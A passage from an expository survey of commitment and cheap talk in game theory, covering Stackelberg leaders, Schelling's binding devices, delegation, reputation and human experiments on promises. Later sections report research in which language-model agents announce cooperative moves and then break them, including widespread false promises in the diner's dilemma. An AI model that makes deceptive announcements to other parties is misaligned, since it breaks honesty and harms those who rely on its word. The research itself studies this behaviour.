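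Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this pattern is general. When a leader with two actions has a mixed best commitment and its payoff drops suddenly at that point, the loss does not vanish as the sample grows. In larger games, too, the leader can usually find a safer policy by moving slightly away from the boundary where the follower changes its reply. The gap between the payoff from such policies and the ideal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations. They found the same fragility in simulated security games with five targets and random payoffs.

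These sudden drops are typical in games that are not zero-sum. *Pure or Unstable* fixes the follower's payoffs and draws the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the best commitment is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that would hurt the leader. A small sample does not hurt a leader committed to a single action, because every observation is the same.

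In zero-sum games, by contrast, a follower who misjudges the policy can only help the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader's best policy guarantees it ½ against a follower who knows the policy, and gives it an expected ¾ against one who has seen a single play. In other games, the leader may also gain if the follower mistakenly chooses an unusually favourable reply. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the most a leader can gain this way above the ideal payoff also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N*, so a leader has little to gain by trying to mislead a follower who has seen many plays.

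## Checking that the first choice cannot be undone

Suppose the leader in the running game announces B, the follower chooses R, and the leader can then reconsider. Against R, B gives the leader 3 and T gives it 4. The leader's *temptation to revise* is the most it can gain by changing its choice after the follower has replied to the original one. Here the temptation is 1. A follower who knows the leader can still switch expects T and plays L, so a commitment that the leader can undo without penalty gives it no advantage.

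A penalty on T larger than 1 removes the leader's temptation to switch to it. With a penalty of 1.5, T gives the leader 0.5 against L and 2.5 against R, while B still gives 1 and 3. B now dominates T, so a follower who knows about the penalty plays R even without seeing the leader's action. The leader plays B and never incurs the penalty. If a switch to T would be detected only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 2.

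A penalty on T can't make the leader play T with probability 2/3. If the penalty is above 1, the leader always plays B, and if it is below 1, the leader always plays T. The penalty must apply only when the leader plays T after drawing B, so somebody must be able to check the draw.

The temptation to change the first choice can be larger than the value of commitment. In the quantity market from an earlier section, the leader produces 1/2 and the follower 1/4. Once the follower has settled on 1/4, the leader's best choice is to cut back to 3/8, which raises its profit from 1/8 to 9/64. The temptation is therefore 1/64, while the value of commitment is 1/72. A leader may have to put more at stake than it can gain by leading.

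### Removing options and sinking money

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprints his bargaining essay, contains the classic statement: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it at work.

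The most direct method is to destroy the tempting option, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Schelling also mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The sign matters as much as the lock, because a thief who doesn't know about the lock may still threaten the driver.

A player who moves second can also gain by giving up an option. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) describe two parties that vote in turn on two laws, each of which matters mainly to one party. If both parties support the law the other wants, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. A party that receives support without returning it gets 4, and the other gets 0. The second party is tempted to take the 4, so the first refuses its support and both get 1. If the second party gives up the option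 of refusing support after receiving it, both get 3.

In Arieli and colleagues' model, a mediator enforces such commitments without knowing anyone's payoffs. They prove that, ties aside, the mediator can always ask two players for commitments in an order that leads to an outcome that no other outcome improves on for both players. Other orders can fail because a player may commit to a mediocre action to protect itself from the other's next commitment. In some four-player games, every order fails for some payoffs.

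Removing options also has risks. The army may find a way to rebuild the bridge, or the other side may have burned its own bridge. Schelling warns that a negotiator can get stuck at a position the other side cannot accept.

Spending money in advance does not always commit the leader to its first choice. If the leader in the running game spends 5 on preparations, its payoffs from T and B both fall by 5 and the temptation is still 1. The investment binds the leader only if it improves B relative to T by more than 1. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) cites a 1977 model by the economist Michael Spence in which a firm builds capacity before a rival decides whether to enter, but may later leave some of it idle. In the quantity market, a leader with room to produce 1/2 would still produce only 1/3 if the extra capacity only raised its limit. Goods that it has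 already made and must sell would stop it from cutting back.

### Contracts that the parties can tear up

Schelling's house buyer ran the risk that the seller would pay the third party to cancel the bet. The committed player can also pay the third party to cancel. Suppose the leader has promised a third party 1.5 if it plays T. Once the follower has settled on R, the leader offers the third party 0.5 to cancel the contract. The third party would get nothing if the leader played B, so it accepts, and the leader plays T and keeps 3.5. A follower who foresees this plays L from the start.

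A contract clause that forbids changes may not prevent them. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the parties can change such a clause like any other. Schelling suggests making it hard to arrange a release from the commitment, for example by betting with many people at once or by using a third party whose business depends on never renegotiating.

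### Agents with secret instructions

A player can let somebody else choose instead of binding itself. Schelling distinguishes agents whose instructions nobody can change in time from agents whose incentives differ from the player's. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

Suppose that the leader in the running game hires a manager and pays a bonus for playing B. If the follower can read the contract and knows that it is final, the follower plays R. Choosing the contract in secret is equivalent to choosing the action in secret, because the follower has to work out what the leader would choose. The leader gets 1 more from a manager who plays T, whatever the follower does, so the follower expects a bonus for T and plays L.

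Showing the follower a contract does not help if the leader can privately replace it afterwards. The follower knows the original contract but still has to predict which contract will be in force when the manager acts.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that secret contracts don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that the agent and the employer have the same preferences over income and effort.

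Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found that delegation can still work when the other side sees that someone has hired an agent but can't see the contract. In their example, a proposer splits $6 with a responder, offering either $1 or $5 and keeping the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder can hire an agent under either a "tough" contract, which pays the agent only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, or a "weak" contract, which pays the agent for accepting either offer.

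The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. It makes the low offer if it thinks the probability of a weak contract is at least one fifth. In one equilibrium, the responder hires nobody because the proposer would suspect a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok find this suspicion unreasonable, since nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer they would have accepted themselves. If the proposer reasons this way, the agent's presence is evidence of a tough contract. If hiring costs $1 in total, the responder ends up with $4 instead of $1.

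This is consistent with Katz's result because the high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game. That equilibrium relied on an empty threat to refuse $1, which the agent makes believable. When choices are unseen, the running example has only one Nash equilibrium, so a visible manager with a secret contract can't help there. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the responder and the agent can't renegotiate once bargaining has begun.

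Making the contracts public would remove the secrecy. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that many countries require listed companies to disclose what they pay their managers. But they report Katz's objection that these disclosures cover only the payments, not the rules used to set them.

### Reputation in place of binding

A leader who is free to revise its first choice may still keep to it if others will remember a change. Suppose the running game continues after each round with probability *δ*, and followers play R until the leader has played T once, then L from then on. By switching to T, the leader gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 at TL instead of 3 at BR. The expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the leader keeps to B if *δ* is at least one half. If everyone knows which round is last, the leader will play T in that round and, by backward induction,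 in every earlier round too.

Schelling points out that a negotiator can stake a reputation on a position only if outsiders learn both the original position and the final outcome, so an opponent may insist on secret talks. A union that negotiates with many employers can stake its reputation in each negotiation, but an employer with one plant and one union can't. An opponent can also make the commitment ambiguous. If a union has promised its members a raise in line with "productivity", the employer can argue that the word has several meanings, and nobody can then tell whether the union gave way.

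The standard example of reputation is a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. Fighting costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it won't fight in the last town, and by backward induction it won't fight in any. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance that the chain is the kind that always fights is enough to keep competitors out of all but the last few towns, because an ordinary chain then has a reason to behave like that kind.

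Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational chain would choose to be tough. In their model, the chain has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan for all the towns, and competitors see a slightly unreliable signal of the plan. In the only equilibrium outcome, competitors enter everywhere and the chain never fights.

This is because a bound chain's plan to fight makes sense only if it keeps out the competitor in the last town where the chain would fight. But an unbound chain would then copy the bound one in all the earlier towns, so that competitor would learn nothing from the chain's record, would still think a fight unlikely, and would enter. As in Bagwell's argument, competitors ignore the signal because they already know which plan a bound chain would choose. Adolph and Wolfstetter don't allow randomised plans,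 which they acknowledge might restore some of the value of commitment.

### Committing to a range

A leader may be able to rule out some actions without committing to one. In the running example, a visible cap on how often the leader plays T works as well as committing to an exact policy. If the leader can't play T more than 66 percent of the time, it will play T exactly 66 percent of the time, since it always wants to play T more. The follower knows this and plays R. A minimum of 66 percent would be useless, because the leader would then play T 100 percent of the time.

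Bizzotto and colleagues study such partial commitments in general. Their model starts with a fixed collection of sets that together cover all of the leader's actions. Play has two steps:

1. The leader publicly picks one of the sets.
2. The leader picks an action from that set while the follower, who can't see this choice, picks its own action.

The leader has no power to commit if the only set contains every action, and full power if every set contains a single action. A division such as "less than 1.5" and "at least 1.5" gives the leader partial power.

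The main example is a market with two identical firms whose cost per unit falls as they produce more. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*². Suppose that one firm, the leader, can commit only to a range of output, either below 1.5 or at least 1.5. If it picks the lower range, both firms produce 5/11, as they would without commitment. If it picks the upper range, the follower produces nothing. The leader would like to cut its output to about 0.83, but the lowest quantity it can choose is 1.5. Producing 1.5 earns it 0.15, compared with 0.124 in the lower range, so it picks the upper range.

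The table adds the benefit to consumers, which is half the square of total output in this market. Total welfare is this benefit plus both firms' profits.

| Leader can commit to | Leader produces | Follower produces | Leader's profit | Consumers' benefit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.124 | 0.413 | 0.661 |
| Any exact quantity | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
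| Less than 1.5, or at least 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 1.125 | 1.275 |

The two-part division is better for consumers and for total welfare than either full commitment or none, but the leader can never do better than with full commitment. A leader with full commitment would produce 1, just enough to keep the follower out. Because the two-part division is crude, to gain anything by committing the leader must produce more than it wants.

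The leader also does at least as well as in its worst equilibrium without commitment if the sets are intervals that don't overlap. Other divisions can leave it worse off. Suppose one set contains the quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the other contains all other quantities. If the leader picks the second set, the follower may expect it to produce only 1/8 and respond with a large quantity. The leader's best reply to that quantity is in the first set, which it has ruled out, and 1/8 is the best choice it has left. To avoid this, the leader picks the first set and produces 1/3, which earns it about 0.08.

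Bizzotto and colleagues also prove that the same outcomes arise if the leader chooses an exact quantity and the follower learns only which set contains it, as long as the follower assumes the leader chose sensibly within the set. A regulator who published only whether a firm's output was above or below 1.5 could therefore have the same effect as the two-part division.

### Preparing an action and carrying it out

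Many choices take time to carry out, and others may see the preparations while there is still time to stop. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, models this with a stag hunt. In one of his numerical examples, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hares get 2.9 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter 0.1. Each round goes as follows:

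1. Both players prepare for one of the two hunts.
2. Each gets an imperfect signal of what the other has prepared.
3. Each decides whether to go ahead or start again. The hunt takes place only if both go ahead, and every restart slightly lowers the value of the eventual payoffs.

If both players are hunting stag, a player who switches to hares lowers their own payoff from 4 to 3. The obstacle to hunting stag together is doubt that the other player will hunt stag. With or without scouting, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hares.

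Kuhle then assumes that each player occasionally prepares for the stag by accident. A player can wait for such an accident by always preparing for the stag and going ahead only when the signal shows that the other has done the same. If accidents happen in one round out of a hundred, signals are almost perfect and each restart reduces payoffs by 0.1 percent, this plan yields about 3.6 against an opponent who otherwise hunts hares, compared with about 2.9 from hunting hares straight away. As signals become more accurate and the loss from restarting shrinks, the probability of a joint stag hunt approaches 1 in every equilibrium.

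The result depends on each player's power to veto the hunt, not on commitment, since players remain free to start again after preparing. If a player can force both plans to go ahead without losing any payoff, a stag hunter can end up alone with a payoff of 0.1, and the game again has the equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt. If forcing reduces a player's payoff by more than a hare hunter could get from it, the result holds again. Kuhle leaves open whether the method would work in the prisoner's dilemma, where, unlike in the stag hunt, players are tempted to abandon the cooperative outcome.

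### When physics rules out the alternatives

A moving body can lose an option without anyone deciding to give it up. *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures when this happens to a humanoid robot shooting at a goal defended by a four-legged robot. It defines the commitment time as the moment when the shooter permanently loses the ability to send the ball to one side of the goal.

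To find the point after which the shooter could no longer switch sides, the researchers stored simulated kicks at various stages, ordered the shooter to switch and recorded where the ball went. The switch succeeded 95 percent of the time when the foot was 0.8 metres from the ball, but only 2 percent of the time at 0.5 metres. The success rate fell below 50 percent at about 0.64 metres, or 0.29 seconds before contact. Moving that threshold from 30 to 70 percent changed the estimated time by only 0.035 seconds.

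Half a second before contact, an observer could predict the final side with about 92 percent accuracy. The shot was therefore predictable but still reversible for roughly 0.2 seconds. A goalkeeper that dives during this interval is acting on a plan the shooter can still change. In one trial with real robots, the shooter changed direction just before contact and the goalkeeper went the wrong way.

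Penalty kicks are zero-sum, so the shooter wants to keep both options for as long as possible, whereas the leader in the running game wants to give one up early, where the other player can see it. The goalkeeper has to weigh the risk that the shooter will switch late against the time it loses by waiting. Against scripted feints, the goalkeeper saved 74 percent of shots when it waited and 50 percent when it acted on its early prediction. Against a shooter that reacted to the goalkeeper, adding the option to wait doubled the accuracy of the predictions but left the save rate at about 25 percent. With a better predictor, accuracy was similar and the goalkeeper saved 47 percent.

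The estimate of 0.29 seconds depends on the shooter's skills. Geng and colleagues tested only a limited set of ways to redirect the kick, and a more agile controller might be able to change sides later.

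## When the first stage produces only an announcement

Suppose the leader in the running example cannot show its action or commit to one. It can only tell the follower "I will play B", and then both players choose without seeing each other's action. The leader's payoff is still 1 higher from T than from B, so the game ends at TL, the same outcome as without the announcement.

As a MAID, this looks almost the same as the game with a visible policy:

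```
   [leader's message] ---------> [follower]
           |                         |
           v                         |
   [leader's action]                 |
             \                      /
              v                    v
            <payoffs of both players>
```

The leader's action is in square brackets here because the leader still has to choose it after sending the message. In the earlier diagram, it was in round brackets because the policy had already fixed its probabilities.

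### Talk never removes an equilibrium

Players can still play any equilibrium of a game without messages after a stage is added in which one of them can talk. Suppose the speaker says the same thing whatever it plans to do, and the listener ignores the message. The speaker can't gain by saying something else, because the listener won't react, and the listener can't gain by paying attention, because the message carries no information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this "babbling" and point out that such an equilibrium always exists.

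Talk can still help players choose among equilibria when a game has more than one. The running game has only one, TL, so a message from the leader can't help in this way. In the battle of the sexes, the players could agree to go to whichever place the message names. But they don't have to, and Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, notes that adding a round of talk does not make coordination the only prediction. That also requires an assumption about how players understand each other's words.

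Farrell and Rabin give the example of two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together. Their town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, anyone at a good restaurant gets 0 and anyone at the station gets −2. Without talking, they might both go to the station because it is the obvious meeting place. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", Roberto could treat this as noise, but Farrell and Rabin write that "people who think like that tend to eat alone". Farrell and Rabin think listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them.

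### Two tests of a statement

They use two tests to answer that question:

- A statement is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it wants to carry it out.
- A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and not when it is false.

Susan's statement passes both tests. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him at Eatery 2 and wants to go there. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to Eatery 2.

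A statement is self-committing exactly when the announced action and the listener's best reply form a Nash equilibrium of the game without talk. In the running game, "I will play B" is therefore not self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because a leader who plans to play T gets 4 if the follower believes the statement and 2 otherwise. "I will play T" is self-committing, but the leader never wants the follower to believe it. The follower can safely believe this statement but learns nothing from it, because it expects T anyway.

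### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which a promise passes one test and fails the other. Each player can cooperate or play safe:

| | Other cooperates | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Play safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is a stag hunt, with equilibrium payoffs of (9, 9) and (7, 7). The promise "I will cooperate" is self-committing, because a speaker whose partner cooperates gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by playing safe. But it is not self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to play safe also wants to be believed. That speaker gets 8 if the partner cooperates and 7 otherwise.

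Every speaker would therefore make the same promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). The listener also needs to believe that the partner will cooperate with probability at least 7/8 for cooperating to be worthwhile, because if that probability is *x*, cooperating gives 9*x* and playing safe gives 8*x* + 7(1 − *x*).

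Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help considerably in bringing the players to the better outcome. Charness explains that the result depends largely on what the speaker expects. A speaker who expects the listener to believe the promise does best by keeping it, while one who expects disbelief plays safe, so the listener's belief or disbelief is consistent with what the speaker then does.

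Farrell suggested in 1988 that the order of the speaker's own decisions matters. Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses an action before speaking, because the listener's trust can't change that action. It is less clearly compelling if the speaker talks first and then chooses.

A speaker who plans to cooperate gains 9 from the listener's trust, while one who plans to play safe gains only 1. If people would give up more than 1 to avoid lying, the promise becomes self-signalling after all.

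Proposals to fix prices or output have the same structure. In the quantity market from earlier sections, two firms that each produce 1/3 earn 1/9 each, but they would earn 1/8 each if both cut back to 1/4. Suppose one firm proposes this and adds that it will return to 1/3 permanently if the other cheats. If the market continues after each period with probability at least 9/17, a firm that expects its rival to follow the plan wants to follow it too, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to accept, because it can earn 9/64 for one period by producing 3/8 while the rival produces 1/4. Farrell and Rabin don't conclude that such proposals are harmless. Antitrust law discourages them, and the experiments Farrell and Rabin cite generally support the law.

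### When both players speak

In Farrell and Rabin's battle of the sexes, Pat gets 2 and Chris gets 1 if they both go to the opera, and the payoffs are reversed if they both go to a prize fight. Neither gets anything if they go to different places. Pat's announcement "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests, so if only Pat can speak, Pat can expect to get 2.

If both players speak at once and name different events, neither statement is credible, although each would have been credible alone. They then have to play the original game without an agreement, and in the equilibrium where both randomise, each expects a payoff of only 2/3. They could instead use the messages to choose an event at random. Each says "odd" or "even" at random, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they don't. Neither can change the odds while the other randomises, and each expects a payoff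 of 1.5. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this and expect each player to argue for their favourite event.

Rabin showed in 1994 that with enough rounds of talk, each player expects at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium, which is 1 here. Either player can secure this payoff by giving up the argument and saying "You choose".

### Experiments with people

In 1992 Russell Cooper and his co-authors tested messages in a game where the safe action always pays 800, while the cooperative action pays 1,000 if both players choose it and nothing to someone who chooses it alone. Charness reports that in the last 11 rounds, both players cooperated 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent when one player could send a message, and 90 percent when both could. In an earlier experiment with a game more like the battle of the sexes, the same team had found two-way messages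 much less effective than one-way messages. A second message is reassuring when both players want the same outcome, but it can contradict the first when they want different outcomes.

The 1992 game doesn't test Aumann's objection, because a player who plans to play safe gets 800 whatever the partner does and so has no reason to mislead anyone. In 1997, Clark, Kay and Sefton instead paid a safe player 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 otherwise. With two-way messages, participants announced cooperation 81 percent of the time and cooperated 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. When both had announced cooperation, they cooperated only half the time, compared with 96 percent when the researchers repeated the experiment with the 1992 payoffs.

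Charness found much more trust in a similar game. His 252 participants, mostly undergraduates in Barcelona, played ten rounds with changing partners. In the main treatment, one player in each pair marked A or B on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play", the other player read it, and then both chose. A was the safe action and B the cooperative one. If both chose B, each got 90, and if both chose A, each got 70. If they chose differently, the player who chose A got 80 and the player who chose B got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game.

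Senders promised cooperation 95 percent of the time, and both players cooperated in 86 percent of pairs, compared with 16 percent without messages. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. In that game, 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate, but only 7 of those 71 did, and 6 of the receivers cooperated in return.

To test Farrell's suggestion, Charness had another set of senders choose their action before they wrote the message. In standard theory this should make no difference, since the receiver sees only the message either way. Yet both players now cooperated in only 38 percent of pairs. Results varied widely among the six groups of players. In one group, both players cooperated after every promise, while in another, players chose the safe action after nearly every promise.

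The table shows how often people kept their promises and how often they would have to keep them for a receiver to gain by trusting them. The two-way rows include only pairs in which both players had promised to cooperate.

| Experiment | Promises kept | Needed for trust to pay |
|---|---|---|
| One-way, message before choice | 94% | 67% to 88% |
| One-way, choice before message | 57% | 86% |
| One-way, prisoner's dilemma | 10% | Trust never pays |
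| Two-way, safe player wants the other to cooperate | 50% | 88% |
| Two-way, safe player doesn't care | 96% | 80% |

In Charness's experiment, senders who wrote the message first played safe in 30 of 330 cases, and in 19 of these they had promised to cooperate. When senders chose first, they played safe in 95 of 180 cases and promised to cooperate in 63 of them. Senders who played safe therefore misreported it about two thirds of the time under either order, as one would expect from Aumann's argument. Promises were more reliable when senders wrote the message first because far fewer of them played safe. With the 1992 payoffs, where a safe player gains nothing by lying, senders who played safe misreported their choice in only 3 of 23 cases.

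It isn't clear why Clark, Kay and Sefton found so much less trust. The payoffs were not the reason, because Charness used the same ones with one-way written messages and both players cooperated in 84 percent of pairs. The difference may be due to the number of players sending messages, the use of paper instead of computers, or the participants themselves.

Players can also judge a partner by past behaviour. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares cheap talk with seeing what the partner did in the previous round, in three simple games. Players cooperated more and coordinated better with either one than with neither. Which one worked better depended on the game, in line with Farrell and Rabin's analysis.

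### Language models that announce their moves

An experimenter can't see what a person intended before making a promise. With language models, one can at least ask for a private plan first. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, did this with three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round went as follows:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce.
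2. The agents made public announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action.

At the end of the round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted each of the others.

Shi and colleagues used six games. In the diner's dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each does better by ordering an expensive dish, but all get 3 if everyone orders a cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. In the El Farol game, going to a bar pays 10 if at most two of the five agents go and −5 otherwise, while staying at home pays 0. In the tragedy of the commons, each agent catches up to five fish, and all get nothing if the total exceeds 15. In the volunteer's dilemma, volunteers get 0 and the others get 1, but everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers. In the public goods game,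 agents contribute to a shared pool that benefits everyone, but each gets back less from their own contribution than they put in. In the weakest-link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort any agent makes.

The table shows how often an agent's action differed from its announcement when all five agents used the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
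| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. The low rates in the weakest-link game fit the two tests. "I will make the highest effort" is self-committing there, and an agent that plans to make less effort gains nothing if the others exceed its effort. In the diner's dilemma, a promise to order cheaply fails both tests.

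The rates don't show whether a broken announcement hurt anybody. In the diner's dilemma, the GPT agents ordered expensive dishes after announcing cheap ones, and got 2 each. The Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones, which gave them almost 3 each. In the El Farol game, nearly all the Llama agents announced they would go and then stayed home, although two of them could have gone and earned 10.

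Announcements can also fail because too many agents make the same one. If an agent convinces the others that it will volunteer, it should do so, since nobody else will. But in the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 98 percent of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer and none did, so all of them got −5.

Some models became more honest over time without becoming more cooperative. In the public goods game, GPT agents broke 97 percent of their announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last. By then they were contributing almost nothing and saying so in their announcements. Claude agents broke 100 percent of their announcements in the first round and 8 percent in the last, and their payoffs imply that by the end they were contributing about two of their five tokens on average.

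In the cases with the most broken announcements, agents had usually already named their eventual action in their private plans. GPT in the volunteer's dilemma was an exception, since only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements were planned and the rest came after the agents had heard one another. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action. Their prompts also repeated the plan to the agent just before it chose, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan.

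### Do messages make models cooperate?

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 pairs of agents on four small open-weight models (Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma). Each pair played ten rounds of one of four games. In half the pairs, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each round, and neither saw the other's message before writing its own. The other half played without messages, as a baseline for measuring the effect of communication.

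With messages, joint cooperation rose from 42 to 72 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 56 to 83 percent in the stag hunt. It also rose from 58 to 83 percent in a game called Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so there is no strategic problem for promises to solve. At least part of the increase must therefore have another cause.

Much of the effect of messages came from stopping agents from constantly switching actions. Without messages, 92 percent of Qwen agents and 83 percent of Granite agents changed their action after every round. Averaged over all models and games, messages cut the rate of switching from 64 to 19 percent. In the stag hunt, Falcon and Gemma already cooperated about 90 percent of the time without messages, and adding messages hardly changed their behavior.

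Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games, replacing the partner's latest message with other text. For Qwen, the real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points, and irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7. When the irrelevant sentences appeared as a message from the partner, they raised the rate by 8 points. For Falcon, irrelevant text had about the same effect as a real message. The researchers did not measure whether agents kept to what they had said.

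Messages can also reduce cooperation or make coordination worse. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages generally made Llama more cooperative in English and Arabic but less so in Vietnamese, and they made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. In repeated battle of the sexes games, GPT-4o learned to coordinate better without messages than with them. Conflicting proposals may be one reason, since both agents sent messages, but the results varied a lot between runs.

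### People playing an AI after a chat

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.8.

In a single round, the promise "I will cooperate" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. In a repeated game, "I will cooperate as long as you do" is self-committing if the match is likely to continue and the partner will retaliate. It is still not self-signalling, because a player who plans to defect in the first round also gains from being believed, getting 37 from a trusting partner and 17 from a suspicious one. The promise therefore resembles the one in Aumann's game.

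People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without a chat and in 84 percent when they could chat with the AI before the match. Chatting before every round raised the rate only to 85 percent. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three matches.

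The chat changed people's behaviour more than the AI's. Even without messages, the AI cooperated in the first round of nearly every match, while people did so only 50 to 65 percent of the time. People seem to have doubted that the AI would cooperate, and a message could reassure them. The sessions without a chat took place at a different university from those with a chat before the match, so differences between the participants may explain part of the chat's apparent effect, though Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this.

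They also compared what players said with what they did. In the chats before a match, speakers announced tit-for-tat 268 times. Tit-for-tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. In 257 of these cases, or 96 percent, the speaker's first decision fitted the rule. But the speaker only had to cooperate once to fit it, and the count combines people with the AI. People stated any rule in only about 102 of their chats, so at least about 166 of the announcements came from the AI.

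Players carried out threats less reliably than they kept promises. When they could chat before every round, they followed their announcements of conditional cooperation 98 percent of the time. In the 108 cases where a partner defected despite a player's threat to punish defection, the player carried out the threat only half the time. A player who can talk to the partner again before the next round may prefer to make peace.

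### When one side's promise is the other side's talk

Two players may also disagree about what an announcement means. After announcing B in the running game, some leaders keep to it and others feel free to change their minds, while some followers rely on the announcement and others ignore it.

| | Follower relies on it | Follower ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps to it | BR: 3, 2 | BL: 1, 0 |
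| Leader feels free to change | TR: 4, 0 | TL: 2, 1 |

The players reach BR if both treat the announcement as binding, and TL if both treat it as talk. If they disagree, the follower gets 0, whichever of them treats it as binding. A leader that keeps its word when the follower doesn't believe it gets only 1, the same as a leader that commits in secret.

A follower who meets many leaders should rely on the announcement if more than a third of them keep to it, because R is the better reply when the probability of T is below two thirds. But every leader gains 1 by breaking its word, whatever the follower does, so leaders have no incentive in the payoffs to keep that share above a third.

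Shi and colleagues think such a mismatch explains their results from mixing models in the diner's dilemma. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round on average, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. In their interpretation, Llama takes the others' announcements as commitments and orders a cheap dish when they promise to do so, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as nonbinding talk and order expensive dishes.

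The gaps are large, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. In groups of its own kind, Llama ordered cheap dishes even though the others announced expensive ones, so it was not simply matching announcements there. Shi and colleagues also found that when the Llama agent announced first among Claude agents, its actions matched their announcements 55 percent of the time, while theirs matched its announcements 80 percent of the time. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the gap was reversed, with the Llama agents earning 4.38 and the GPT agents about 1.5. An agent that orders a cheap dish loses money to those that order expensive ones, whatever its reason.

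A shared understanding of announcements doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, about 90 percent of both models' first announcements were false promises to order cheap dishes. By the fourth round, all the agents announced expensive dishes and ordered them. Their trust rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

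## Committing in advance to what will be reported

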